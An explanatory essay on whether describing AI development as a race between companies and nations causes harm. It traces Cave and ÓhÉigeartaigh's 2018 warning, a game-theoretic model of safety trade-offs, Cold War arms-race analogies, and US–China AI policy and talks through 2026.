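# Race framing in writing about AI governance: Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh's warning and the replies to it

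## What Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh argued in 2018

In their five-page paper *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh warned that describing the development of artificial intelligence as a race is dangerous in itself, even if nobody is racing. They argued that such talk hinders broad debate about AI and can start the race it describes. Writers on AI governance (the laws, standards and institutions that steer the technology) still cite the paper, and many have become wary of race language and of publicity for competition over advanced AI. Others reply that the race is real and that governments should hear about it.

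### The setting in 2017

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh were executive directors of research centres at the University of Cambridge, Cave at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and ÓhÉigeartaigh at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), according to CSER's *Best Paper Award* (2018). They dated their text 15 November 2017, near the end of a year in which there was much talk of an AI race. Vladimir Putin had declared that the nation leading in AI would "become the ruler of the world", and China had set itself the goal of global leadership in AI by 2030. *Killer Apps* (2019), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, opens with both examples.

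China's goal was part of its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which has three steps. The first was fairly modest. According to AIhub's *AI scientific policies in China* (2020), the government expected companies and research facilities to make important progress by 2020 on theory and core technologies, including autonomous systems and the joint behaviour of many AI agents. AIhub also lists an "open, collaborative" system of innovation among China's main missions in the field. In his slides *AGI: Racing and cooperating*, ÓhÉigeartaigh highlighted a different aim, to build "China's first-mover advantage". China's plans can be read as a science policy or as the start of a race.

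Companies used the same language. In *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*, Conn (2017) quoted Elon Musk's view that AI companies "kind of have to race", since a rival that races will crush one that doesn't. She was writing for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, about "Race Avoidance", one of the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, under which teams should cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety. People were therefore already worried about corner-cutting months before Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh finished their paper, which added a worry about language.

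### The terms

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh's argument depends on the difference between race framing and an actual race. Race framing (or race rhetoric) means describing AI development as a contest that one side will win and the others lose, whether or not such a contest exists. In an actual race, rivals speed up their work because each is trying to reach the same goal first. Either can occur without the other. A minister can make speeches about a race that nobody is running, and two laboratories can race without telling anyone. If the speeches cause a race, the belief behind them was a self-fulfilling prophecy, meaning a belief that is false or unproven at first but leads people to act in ways that make it true.

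In many versions of the race, the finishing line is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Whoever gets there first might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a phrase the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* quotes his definition, under which the holder has advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination".

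Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh discuss more than a race to AGI. Their abstract doesn't mention AGI, and they describe race rhetoric as appearing "sometimes in a military context, but also more broadly". In his slides, ÓhÉigeartaigh distinguishes present-day AI, where he sees many different competitions with different and changing leaders, from a race to AGI, which might not have room for many winners and whose leader might become unassailable. He put question marks after both points about AGI and wrote "Beliefs matter" underneath.

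### The argument

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh presented the paper in New Orleans on 2 February 2018. David Abel, a researcher at Brown University, was in the audience, and Abel (2018), in *AAAI 2018 Notes*, wrote down the structure of the talk. Together with the abstract, his notes give an argument that runs roughly like this:

1. People increasingly describe AI development as a race for strategic advantage.
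2. The description has some basis. Industry groups compete for a limited pool of talented researchers, and states such as China have announced that they mean to lead.
3. The description does harm even without a race. It hinders necessary debate and consultation, and it can spark an actual race.
4. An actual race gives developers an incentive to cut corners on safety and governance, and it increases the risk of conflict.
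5. If somebody wins the race, power concentrates in the winner's hands, which brings risks of abuse and of conflict.
6. People could describe the same work in other ways, and these would foster collaboration and responsible progress.
7. Researchers should therefore promote the other descriptions and lobby policymakers for them.

The division of harms by stage comes from the talk. In the abstract, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh mention the risks "of the AI race narrative and of an actual competitive race" together, without specifying which come from the narrative and which from the race.

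Rhetoric by itself can cause only two harms, and one is much larger than the other. The smaller is damage to debate, which requires neither an arms race nor AGI. It happens as soon as people treat consultation as a delay they have no time for, as a government in a hurry easily might. The larger is that talk of a race could start one. If it can, the people who talked up the race are partly responsible for everything that follows, even if that includes one side dominating the rest. Otherwise, the case against race framing rests only on the harm to debate, which is real but far from catastrophic.

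Abel wrote only that rhetoric "can spark" a race, which a single historical instance would make true. He recorded no mechanism and no estimate of how often this happens, so evidence would have to come from elsewhere, for instance from past arms races in which one side misjudged the other. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh also made their own causal claim harder to test by conceding that the rhetoric "reflects real shifts in strategy". If companies were already competing for researchers in 2017, some of the people who spoke of a race were reporting what they saw. Anyone who later finds more race talk followed by more racing has to work out whether the talk had any effect or whether both grew out of the same competition.

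Corner-cutting and conflict are risks of the race itself. The Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene explained the incentive to cut corners in Conn's article. A developer who skimps on safety raises the chance of harm to everybody in order to raise the chance of a private gain, which makes sense only if the developer expects a disproportionate share of the benefits of winning. Sharing the prize would therefore weaken the incentive, which matters for the remedies below. Abel's heading for these harms, though, is "Risks of rhetoric and a race", with both present at once. That leaves open how much harm a race would do without the rhetoric, and whether a developer who merely believes in a race would cut the same corners. The second seems quite likely, because a laboratory that believes a competitor is close behind has the same reason to skip a test whether or not the competitor exists.

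Victory is a separate danger, because a winner could build its system safely, fight no war on the way, and still end up with more power than any state or company ought to have. By Abel's account, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh argued that if the power and benefits of AI are spread widely, it matters less who gets there first. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's, both hold instead that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. The 2018 argument offers little to persuade someone who thinks that a rival's victory would be a disaster and that no sharing arrangement would hold.

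### The advice to researchers

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh proposed three alternatives to the race narrative. People could present AI as a project for the global good, stress cooperation on safety-critical systems, or describe responsible development as the way to build public trust.

These are framings in the strict sense, because they describe the same activity in different ways. The proposal to spread AI's power and benefits would instead change what the winner of a race stands to gain. That would weaken the incentive Greene described, which a change of vocabulary alone cannot do. ÓhÉigeartaigh seems to have seen this. In his slides he put "Rhetoric" first among the things people could do now, but his open questions included models for a joint AGI project and for a global agreement on sharing AGI's benefits. He also asked what would be "good enough", which suggests he did not expect to get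 the ideal version.

According to Abel's record, the speakers raised the possibility that researchers' talk about the power of AI could be an information hazard, meaning true information that causes harm when it spreads. Such talk could presumably encourage racing, because the more powerful people think a technology is, the more they want it before anyone else has it. The speakers concluded that researchers should promote positive narratives directly and take them to policymakers.

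Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh evidently did not think that researchers should keep quiet about race dynamics. They had just explained in public what a race would do, and their abstract gives the research community a role in responding to the risks of a race, which would be hard to do without mentioning it. ÓhÉigeartaigh's slides end on the question "How do we talk about an AGI race?", which he left open. A researcher who believes that competition is intensifying, and is asked by a minister whether a rival country is ahead, gets little help from the instruction to promote a positive narrative. The researcher might feed the race by answering honestly or mislead the minister by giving a cheerful answer.

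### What kind of paper it was

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* is a short conceptual argument. It identifies risks and proposes responses, but does not measure how race rhetoric affects officials, companies or the public. The paper was presented at the first AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics and Society (AIES). According to AIES's *Program Guide* (2018), speakers in each session had ten minutes each, including questions, and a twenty-minute panel followed the talks. Two of the other three talks in the session also discussed arms races. One proposed an international AI organisation whose first aims would include avoiding an arms race, and the other named arms races among the competitive pressures that make AI accidents worse.

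During the questions, Cave borrowed a joke usually credited to Gandhi, saying that evidence-driven policy "would be a wonderful idea" but sadly didn't happen all that often. Anyone who thinks this has good reason to care about narratives, because the stories governments believe may settle what they do when evidence does not. Cave's remark could also apply to the paper, which asked policymakers to change their story without much evidence of the old one's effects.

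The paper shared the conference's best paper award with a study of how to visualise the inner workings of game-playing AI systems (AIES, *Best Paper Award*, 2018). The Partnership on AI, which brings together leading AI companies, sponsored the prize. The judges evidently thought the argument good and timely, but they had no experiment or dataset to check, so the award is very weak evidence about whether race talk causes races.

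### How later writers took it up

Thilo Hagendorff cited the paper a year later in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of ethical guidelines for AI, and adopted its distinction between the race narrative and an actual race. He went further than Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh had in their talk, writing that precaution and cooperation suffer whether the race is "a mere narrative or a harsh reality". On his account, the rhetoric alone is enough to strip ethical considerations out of research, because people in a hurry come to see them as impediments. If belief in a race already makes developers careless, race framing does harm even when no race follows, and the case against it depends less on the claim that talk starts races. Like Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, Hagendorff had no measurements to support his argument. He was also much less cautious than they were about whether a race existed. He thought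 one had "long since established itself" in practice, and that only an end to thinking in terms of in-groups and out-groups could turn it into global cooperation.

CNAS published a similar judgement the same spring from inside the American defence debate, where one might have expected more support for racing. It argued that the arms race narrative rests on a mistaken idea of the risks from AI and adds significant new ones. The paper has since been cited in work on different subjects, such as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). A citation is weak evidence of agreement, though the second of these has "Self-Fulfilling Prophecy" in its subtitle. In 2025 ÓhÉigeartaigh made a more pointed claim, which MINT Lab's *AI in War and by the Military* summarises as saying that the story of a US–China race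 to AGI is largely a Western promotion.

Cambridge has remained a centre for this line of criticism. In June 2026 the university's Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) published an anthology against viewing AI as a zero-sum competition, with contributors including the war historian Lawrence Freedman and the former Japanese foreign minister Taro Kono. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports their warning that the race framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can become self-fulfilling. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh had given a very similar warning eight years earlier.

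Race rhetoric has since grown and moved from speeches into official recommendations. *Against racing to AGI* collects some American examples. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. OpenAI has argued that certain regulations, including rules on using copyrighted material, would hurt the country's chances against China. The US government put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI Action Plan.

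## Whether talk of a race can create one

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh warned that rhetoric could spark a race, but they did not spell out how. The steps would have to be something like these:

1. Talk of a race convinces influential people that a rival is close.
2. Those people change policy. They might spend more, drop safety rules or cut the rival off from key technology.
3. The rival sees this and takes alarm.
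4. The rival speeds up its own work, and the race is now real.

The rival's alarm and response form what international relations scholars call a security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself alarm another, whose response leaves both less safe. This can happen even if neither state is aggressive, because each can't tell what the other's preparations are for and plans for the worse case. The dilemma also reinforces itself, because once the rival has sped up, the people who first warned of a race can cite this as proof.

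Talk creates a race only if every step happens, although the first step may be enough to make developers cut corners.

### What a belief does to safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a small mathematical model of teams competing to make the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses how much care to take, *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c − s* builds the AI first, so taking more care slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

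How much a team will risk depends on its "enmity", *e*, towards the others. It values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, so a team with enmity 0 doesn't mind who wins, and one with enmity 1 thinks a rival's safe, working AI is as bad as a disaster.

Two teams are at enmity 1, and the first has a capability of 0.6. It believes that its rival has 0.5 and will take no care at all, which would give the rival a score of 0.5. The first team therefore thinks it can win only by keeping its own safety under 0.1, which means a better than 90% chance of disaster if it wins. If it believed the rival was at 0.2, it could keep its safety at almost 0.4 and still expect to win. So if the rival really is at 0.2, but someone has persuaded the first team that it is at 0.5, the team gives up three quarters of the safety it could have had to beat a competitor that was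 never close. The mistaken belief is an addition to Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which teams that know each other's capabilities know the true ones, but the arithmetic is the same.

Enmity also changes the result. If the leader has a capability advantage of Δ and chooses safety level *s*, the other team can still win by dropping its own safety just below *s* − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the level of enmity. The two payoffs are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, so this is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the other team a reason to undercut it. With a lead of 0.1, that level is 0.1 at enmity 1 and 0.2 at enmity 0.5, because the team behind has less reason to gamble when enmity is lower.

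Race rhetoric could plausibly shrink the lead people think they have, by claiming that a rival is only months behind, and raise enmity, by claiming that the rival's victory would end freedom.

Armstrong and colleagues also asked what happens as teams learn more about capabilities, and found, to their surprise, that knowledge makes things worse. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster with two teams:

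| Setting | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, capabilities spread between 0 and 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, capabilities spread between 0 and 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the model, when capabilities vary widely, cutting corners on safety rarely changes who wins, so a team that knows nothing about anyone's position, including its own, doesn't do it. But a team that knows it has a close rival has a strong reason to cut corners. It is always safest if no team knows any position, but when enmity is low and capability matters little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's position than only their own.

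Taken literally, this is an argument against telling anyone which team is ahead, even truthfully. But the model assumes that a team without information still works from the correct odds. Real governments without information guess, and they may guess badly. In the example above, the truth about the rival would have quadrupled the level of safety that the leading team thought it could maintain.

The model can't show that talk starts a race, because its teams are already racing and can't drop out. Evidence for that claim has to come from history.

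### Two nuclear scares

On 2 August 1939 Albert Einstein, prompted by the physicist Leo Szilárd, signed a letter urging President Roosevelt to support atomic research. German scientists had been the first to split the uranium atom, and many physicists, some of them refugees from the Nazis, feared that Hitler would get a bomb first. Roosevelt approved an atomic programme in October 1941. In June 1942 Germany decided against a comparable effort because its experts expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and other weapons needed the labour and materials. The Manhattan Project continued, costing about 0.4% of American GDP at its peak, and the United States dropped atomic bombs on Japan three months after Germany surrendered.

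This is strong evidence that belief in a race can drive policy, but much weaker evidence for the rest of the chain. The scientists made their case in private, so public rhetoric had little to do with it. The American project also did not alarm Germany into speeding up its own work, so the belief in a race with Germany never became true. The Soviet Union did follow, testing a bomb in August 1949 with much help from espionage, but Stalin might well have wanted one anyway.

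The "missile gap" fits the chain better. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched the Sputnik satellite in October. In November, a panel advising President Eisenhower warned in the Gaither Report that the United States was falling behind. By the summer of 1958, the US Air Force and the CIA expected several hundred Soviet missiles by 1960 or 1961, but the Soviets had decided in 1958 against a large build-up. The United States had about forty missiles in 1961, and Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, a think tank that worked on nuclear strategy, recalled in *The Doomsday Machine* that new intelligence that year showed the Soviets had four.

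Talk plainly mattered in the Cold War missile race, and some of the most damaging talk came from the Soviet Union, which was behind. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". Americans believed him and built their own missiles perhaps five years sooner than they otherwise would have. The Soviet build-up began several years later. The security dilemma may explain part of it, but the Soviet Union had other reasons to want more missiles, including its retreat in the Cuban crisis of 1962.

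Two chosen cases don't show how often people imagine a race, since anyone can find two that suit an argument. Governments also underestimate their rivals. American officials expected the Soviets to need about a decade to build an atomic bomb, and the Soviets did it in four years. But in the 1970s the Soviets made the missile-gap mistake in reverse, when they ran an enormous biological weapons programme partly because they wrongly assumed that the Americans were secretly keeping theirs.

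The best defence of the two nuclear stories is that they were meant as cautionary tales, not as a sample. They show that clever, well-meaning people with access to secret intelligence can race against a rival who isn't racing. That is a good reason to check before racing, but it doesn't establish whether a given race is imaginary.

### Whether race messages change minds

Khrushchev's boasts convinced officials who had little other information. It is easier to test whether race messages persuade the public. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, then at the University of Oxford, ran an experiment with 2,000 American adults in June 2018 and published it the following year in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*. All participants read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. One group read nothing more. The others also read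 a short news article that urged America to stay ahead, warned that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, or combined that warning with an appeal to common humanity.

Zhang and Dafoe then asked people whether the United States should invest more in military AI, even if that made the race worse, and whether it should cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. The call to stay ahead barely changed the answers. Only the plain warning about war had a clear effect, reducing support for military investment by roughly a quarter.

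This counts against the view that nationalist race talk easily creates a demand for racing. It even suggests that describing a race along with its dangers can make people less keen on it. But the comparison group had also read that a race was beginning, so the experiment didn't compare race framing with its absence, as a test of Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh's claim would have to. And the participants were ordinary Americans, who don't set AI policy.

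Other evidence also suggests that the public doesn't simply absorb the official story. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares how American officials, Chinese state media and internet users in both countries discussed DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model drew wide attention in January 2025. American officials saw the Nvidia chips behind R1 as a sign that a chokepoint had leaked, while Chinese state media saw them as a sign that a blockade had failed. Users of the American forum Reddit mostly talked about Nvidia's share price. On Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, engineers who were cheering for DeepSeek pointed out that it still depended on Nvidia's software. So if race talk affects policy, it probably does so through the few hundred people who write policy.

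### Race arguments against regulation

Industry has aimed the argument at those people. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a website, funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, that warned Californians the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but his main stated objection was that the bill applied to models based on their size and cost, regardless of how risky their uses were. The race argument may have helped create the pressure on him, but the veto is poor evidence that the argument was decisive.

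In the next big test, warnings of a race did not persuade the Senate. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Its supporters warned that America would otherwise lose the AI arms race to China, as Abiri (2025) recounts in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

People sometimes cite a race to justify a decision already made. President Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, the same day DeepSeek released R1. David Sacks, then the White House's AI chief, later said that R1 had shown how competitive the race was and that Trump had been right to revoke the order. R1 can hardly have caused a decision made that day. Officials have also used the race to justify opposite policies. Biden's officials restricted China's access to advanced chips in order to win, whereas Sacks,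 Transformer reports, thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own.

Abiri calls the underlying idea the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to gain security through dominance in AI. He doesn't try to show that the race is imaginary. He accepts the goal of national security and asks whether deregulation achieves it, which depends on three things:

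- **The lead has to last.** Abiri points out that the measured performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two in thirteen months.
- **Regulation has to slow developers down substantially.** He argues that clear rules often help, because uncertainty about liability discourages investment.
- **The extra speed has to make the country safer overall.** He expects the reverse, since weaker oversight would make it easier for others to misuse the same technology, for instance to build biological weapons.

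Abiri's second point conflicts with the assumption in Armstrong and colleagues' model that precautions always slow development. If some precautions cause no delay, a frightened developer has no reason to drop them, though it might still do so if it has come to see every rule as a delay. However, Abiri's evidence on innovation comes largely from environmental regulation, and holding back a finished AI model for months of testing may not resemble fitting a cleaner car engine.

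There is much less evidence that American policy alarms people in China. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens with the statement that "the United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in AI". Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference when the plan came out. According to Transformer, one Chinese participant at a meeting there said that the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is the effect the chain predicts, but it is only one person's remark. The Transformer article also draws on a paper its writer co-wrote with ÓhÉigeartaigh, so it isn't independent support for his view.

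Export controls give a fuller example. To comply with them, Nvidia made a weaker chip, the H800, for sale in China, and DeepSeek trained R1 on it. Liu and Widder write that Washington treated DeepSeek's success with the weaker chip as a reason for more controls, while Chinese state media concluded that sanctions only pushed Chinese firms to innovate on their own. Liu and Widder see a general pattern in which people use claims about a race to justify spending and restrictions, then cite those measures as proof of the race.

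Their study shows how officials justified their policies, but it can't show what those policies would have been if nobody had mentioned a race. Still, the pattern has continued. In November 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that China was ordering few of the better Nvidia chips it was allowed to buy because it was trying to build its own supply (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He thought China was probably many years behind. Restrictions seem to have encouraged a rival effort, although China might have wanted its own chips anyway.

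### The US–China talks of 2026

Critics of race framing also say that it blocks cooperation. Negotiations over AI between the American and Chinese governments in the autumn of 2026 tested that claim, because American officials were talking of winning at the same time.

In September Trump told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that on the day he welcomed Xi Jinping to Washington, he said he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. Two days later the governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new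 working groups could keep disputes from escalating. The governments also planned to discuss AI's risks and benefits again in November.

Bessent wanted that month's meeting in Shenzhen to go further. He said at a dinner in New York on 11 November that he hoped for a joint system of risk notifications and an exchange of standards for testing large models, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). Five days later his government tightened its restrictions on chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Trump and Xi met on 19 November and agreed that AI should have at least minimum guardrails, but Trump admitted that they hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump also spoke against global rules that might constrain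 AI, while Xi urged coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

The next day, Bessent described the most definite result. He said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that this had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview, he said American laboratories had to keep their lead.

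So race talk does not make cooperation impossible. Earlier in 2026, Bessent had argued that the real threat to AI safety was letting another country set the global standard, yet he later spoke for the American side on these agreements. Race talk may still keep cooperation shallow. Neither an incident channel nor a promise to keep humans involved in military decisions requires a laboratory to slow down, and the governments announced no limits on what their companies may build. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but have both professed AI's value for global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult. Her explanation would hold even if everyone stopped using the word "race", as long as both governments still thought AI would bring them wealth and military power.

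### Incentives as the rival explanation

The most serious alternative to the self-fulfilling prophecy is that the prospect of profits and military strength could be driving both the talk of a race and the competition. Most of the recent evidence fits this account just as well as Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh's. One would expect export controls, lobbying campaigns and shallow agreements from governments and companies pursuing their interests.

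The missile gap is harder to explain by incentives alone. Americans had an incentive to race only because they falsely believed the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles, and they believed it partly because Khrushchev had said so. So talk can itself help create a race, at least where facts about the rival are hard to get.

Belief in a race doesn't always lead to racing, either. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic announced a precautionary slowdown in AI development, while warning that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. Sam Altman scaled back OpenAI's work the same month and wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Both men took the competition seriously but slowed down anyway. Someone looking only at incentives, or only at rhetoric, would not have predicted this.

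Incentives probably account for most of the competition over AI, and talk probably affects how desperate it becomes. Companies would want to build better models than their rivals even if nobody called it a race. But most officials rely on other people's descriptions to judge how close a rival is and how terrible its victory would be. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, those two beliefs determine how cautious the leader thinks it can be without losing.

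## Whether AI development is a race

The simplest reply to Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh is that people talk about a race because there is one. Brookings' podcast *The Beijing Brief* (2026) includes clips of two American cabinet members talking this way about AI. Scott Bessent said that China was "trailing substantially", and Doug Burgum, the interior secretary, said that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race".

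Calling something a race can imply up to three things:

1. At least two parties are trying to win the same thing.
2. There is a finish line, or a prize that the winner gets to keep.
3. Going faster serves the party that does it.

An Olympic sprint passes all three tests: someone can finish first, the prize lasts, and speed is an advantage. Two bakeries on one street compete for the same customers, but neither can ever finish first. Rivals can be in a race without passing the second or third test, but race framing implies a lasting prize, and the argument for dropping safety rules because of a race also depends on speed being an advantage.

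### What the Chinese government wants

In a book chapter, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, ÓhÉigeartaigh disputed that the US and China are in a race. A race, he wrote, "needs at least two competitors trying to win", and he said the story of a contest for global dominance came almost entirely from the West. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) quote this passage in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, along with two concessions. ÓhÉigeartaigh accepted that there is a race to AGI, but said it is mostly between American companies. He also thought it plausible that AI would eventually let a leader keep its advantage indefinitely. His case therefore rests mainly on what China is trying to do.

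China's published plans support his view. The AI+ Initiative, the main national blueprint, is about spreading AI through industry and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 does mention general AI, but commits China only to "explore development paths" for it. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that achieving AGI was not the goal of Chinese policymakers.

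Spending is better evidence than plans, because a government can omit an ambition from a document more easily than it can hide data centres. Transformer reports no concerted effort by the Chinese state to pool the country's computing power, which a state-led AGI project would need. In The Wire China, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, also saw no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. They wrote that most of Beijing's influential advisers doubted AGI was close.

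Some evidence suggests that AI development is a race. Abiri records that in 2018 Xi Jinping ordered China to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies". Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI the company's primary objective, and the heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu, another Chinese developer, have said they are pursuing it too. Amadori and colleagues also cite an announced investment of 1 trillion yuan in AI and robotics, and reports that China had warned its leading AI figures against travelling to the United States.

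None of this shows that the Chinese state is racing to AGI, because the "high ground" could mean chips or factory robots. Still, a Chinese company that wants AGI and stays a few months behind is a real competitor, whatever Beijing's planners intend. Transformer plays down the companies' ambitions by noting that Zhipu raised about $2 billion, whereas Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI, but Zhipu is a start-up and Alibaba can afford far more.

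Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, found that China was not obviously trying to reach superintelligence first, "at any rate in public". Such an effort could be secret, as the Manhattan Project was. They also doubt that Washington has consistently raced, because it has let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

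American aims are rather muddled. The commission that advised Congress in 2024 wanted a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Under Trump, however, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and David Sacks said that winning meant getting the world to run on American technology, which is a different goal from acquiring AGI.

Even Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher and the best-known advocate of racing, wrote about Chinese mobilisation as something still to come. He warned in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that China would be a formidable adversary "if and when" its Communist Party mobilised. He and ÓhÉigeartaigh largely agree about where China stood in 2024, but they disagree about whether America should race before China does.

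### Who promoted the story

In April 2026 ÓhÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim followed the story's American promoters in *When the Chips Are Down*. Transformer's article, which is based largely on that paper, gives these examples:

| Who | What they said | What they sought or gained |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI, 2017 | China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Sought billions in government funding |
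| Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook, 2018 | Restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave America behind China | Sought lighter regulation |
| Alexandr Wang, Scale AI | China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States | A $249 million defence deal in 2022 |
| Alex Karp, Palantir | Either "we own AI" or China and Russia do | Government contracts worth up to $10 billion |
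| Leopold Aschenbrenner, 2024 | The free world's survival was at stake | Started a hedge fund that now manages over $1.5 billion |

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, also identified the industry and the American defence establishment as the loudest promoters of the idea that AI development is a race.

People who stand to gain from a claim can still be right, and Transformer allows that some of these people sincerely believe what they say. The most damaging example is Altman's, because an intelligence official who heard his claim later concluded that it "was just being used as a sales pitch". The other examples mostly show that the race story is useful, even to companies that disagree about chip exports, such as Anthropic, which wants tighter controls, and Nvidia, which opposes them. The story's usefulness is a reason to discount its popularity as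 evidence, but it isn't evidence about what Beijing is doing. Chinese officials also have a reason to seem uninterested in a race, since alarm in Washington leads to export controls.

### Whether a lead would last

Aschenbrenner expected that once AI took over AI research, progress would become so fast that "a lead of mere months could be decisive", even against a rival with nuclear weapons.

A lead of a few months might matter if AI capability grows fast enough. If capability, on some measure, doubles every year and China is six months behind, China has about 71% of America's capability. If capability doubles every month instead, the same six-month delay leaves China with less than 2%. But if growth later returns to a doubling every year and China is still six months behind, it gets back to 71%.

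A leader that wants a permanent advantage therefore has to act while it is still ahead. According to Arbel and Tokson's *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), it would have to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research, or threaten it into permanent submission. Few people who hear a politician promise to win the race have that in mind. Aschenbrenner hoped instead that China would see that it had lost and accept American terms in exchange for non-interference and a share of the benefits. Rendall and colleagues object that China might start a war before that point.

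Arbel and Tokson also doubt that anyone could keep a large lead, because knowledge about AI leaks out. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering. OpenAI disclosed little about its methods, but competitors learned from the release that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released a rival model four months later. Companies also train their models on the answers of other companies' models. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers of doing this through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Arbel and Tokson admit that leads in stealth aircraft and in the most advanced chipmaking machines have lasted decades, because those depend on factories and hard-won manufacturing skill. So a lead in chips might well outlast a lead in models.

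In May 2026 they also doubted that AI would improve itself fast enough to give anyone a durable lead. Later evidence has counted against their view on speed. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. But he added that this was starting to happen across the industry. If several companies get the same boost at about the same time, progress can be extremely fast without any of them gaining a durable lead.

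Writers at the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, have taken both sides on whether AI development is a race. One argues that Chinese laboratories would probably develop superintelligence after American ones did, much as other countries built nuclear weapons after the United States, unless the first to develop it immediately gained a decisive advantage. Another argues that the winner's monopoly would last almost forever, which gives each side a reason to launch an unsafe system before the other can. Nobody has ever had such a monopoly, so the question can't be settled from history.

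### Whether speed serves the one who speeds

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, accepts that people are racing but doubts that it is in their interest. She argued in *Time* in 2023 that AI is not an arms race. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) compares AI development to several cities hauling wooden horses through their gates, each afraid that its enemies will get such a prize first. Nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. The cities are racing, but the fact that its neighbours are hurrying gives no city a reason to want the biggest horse.

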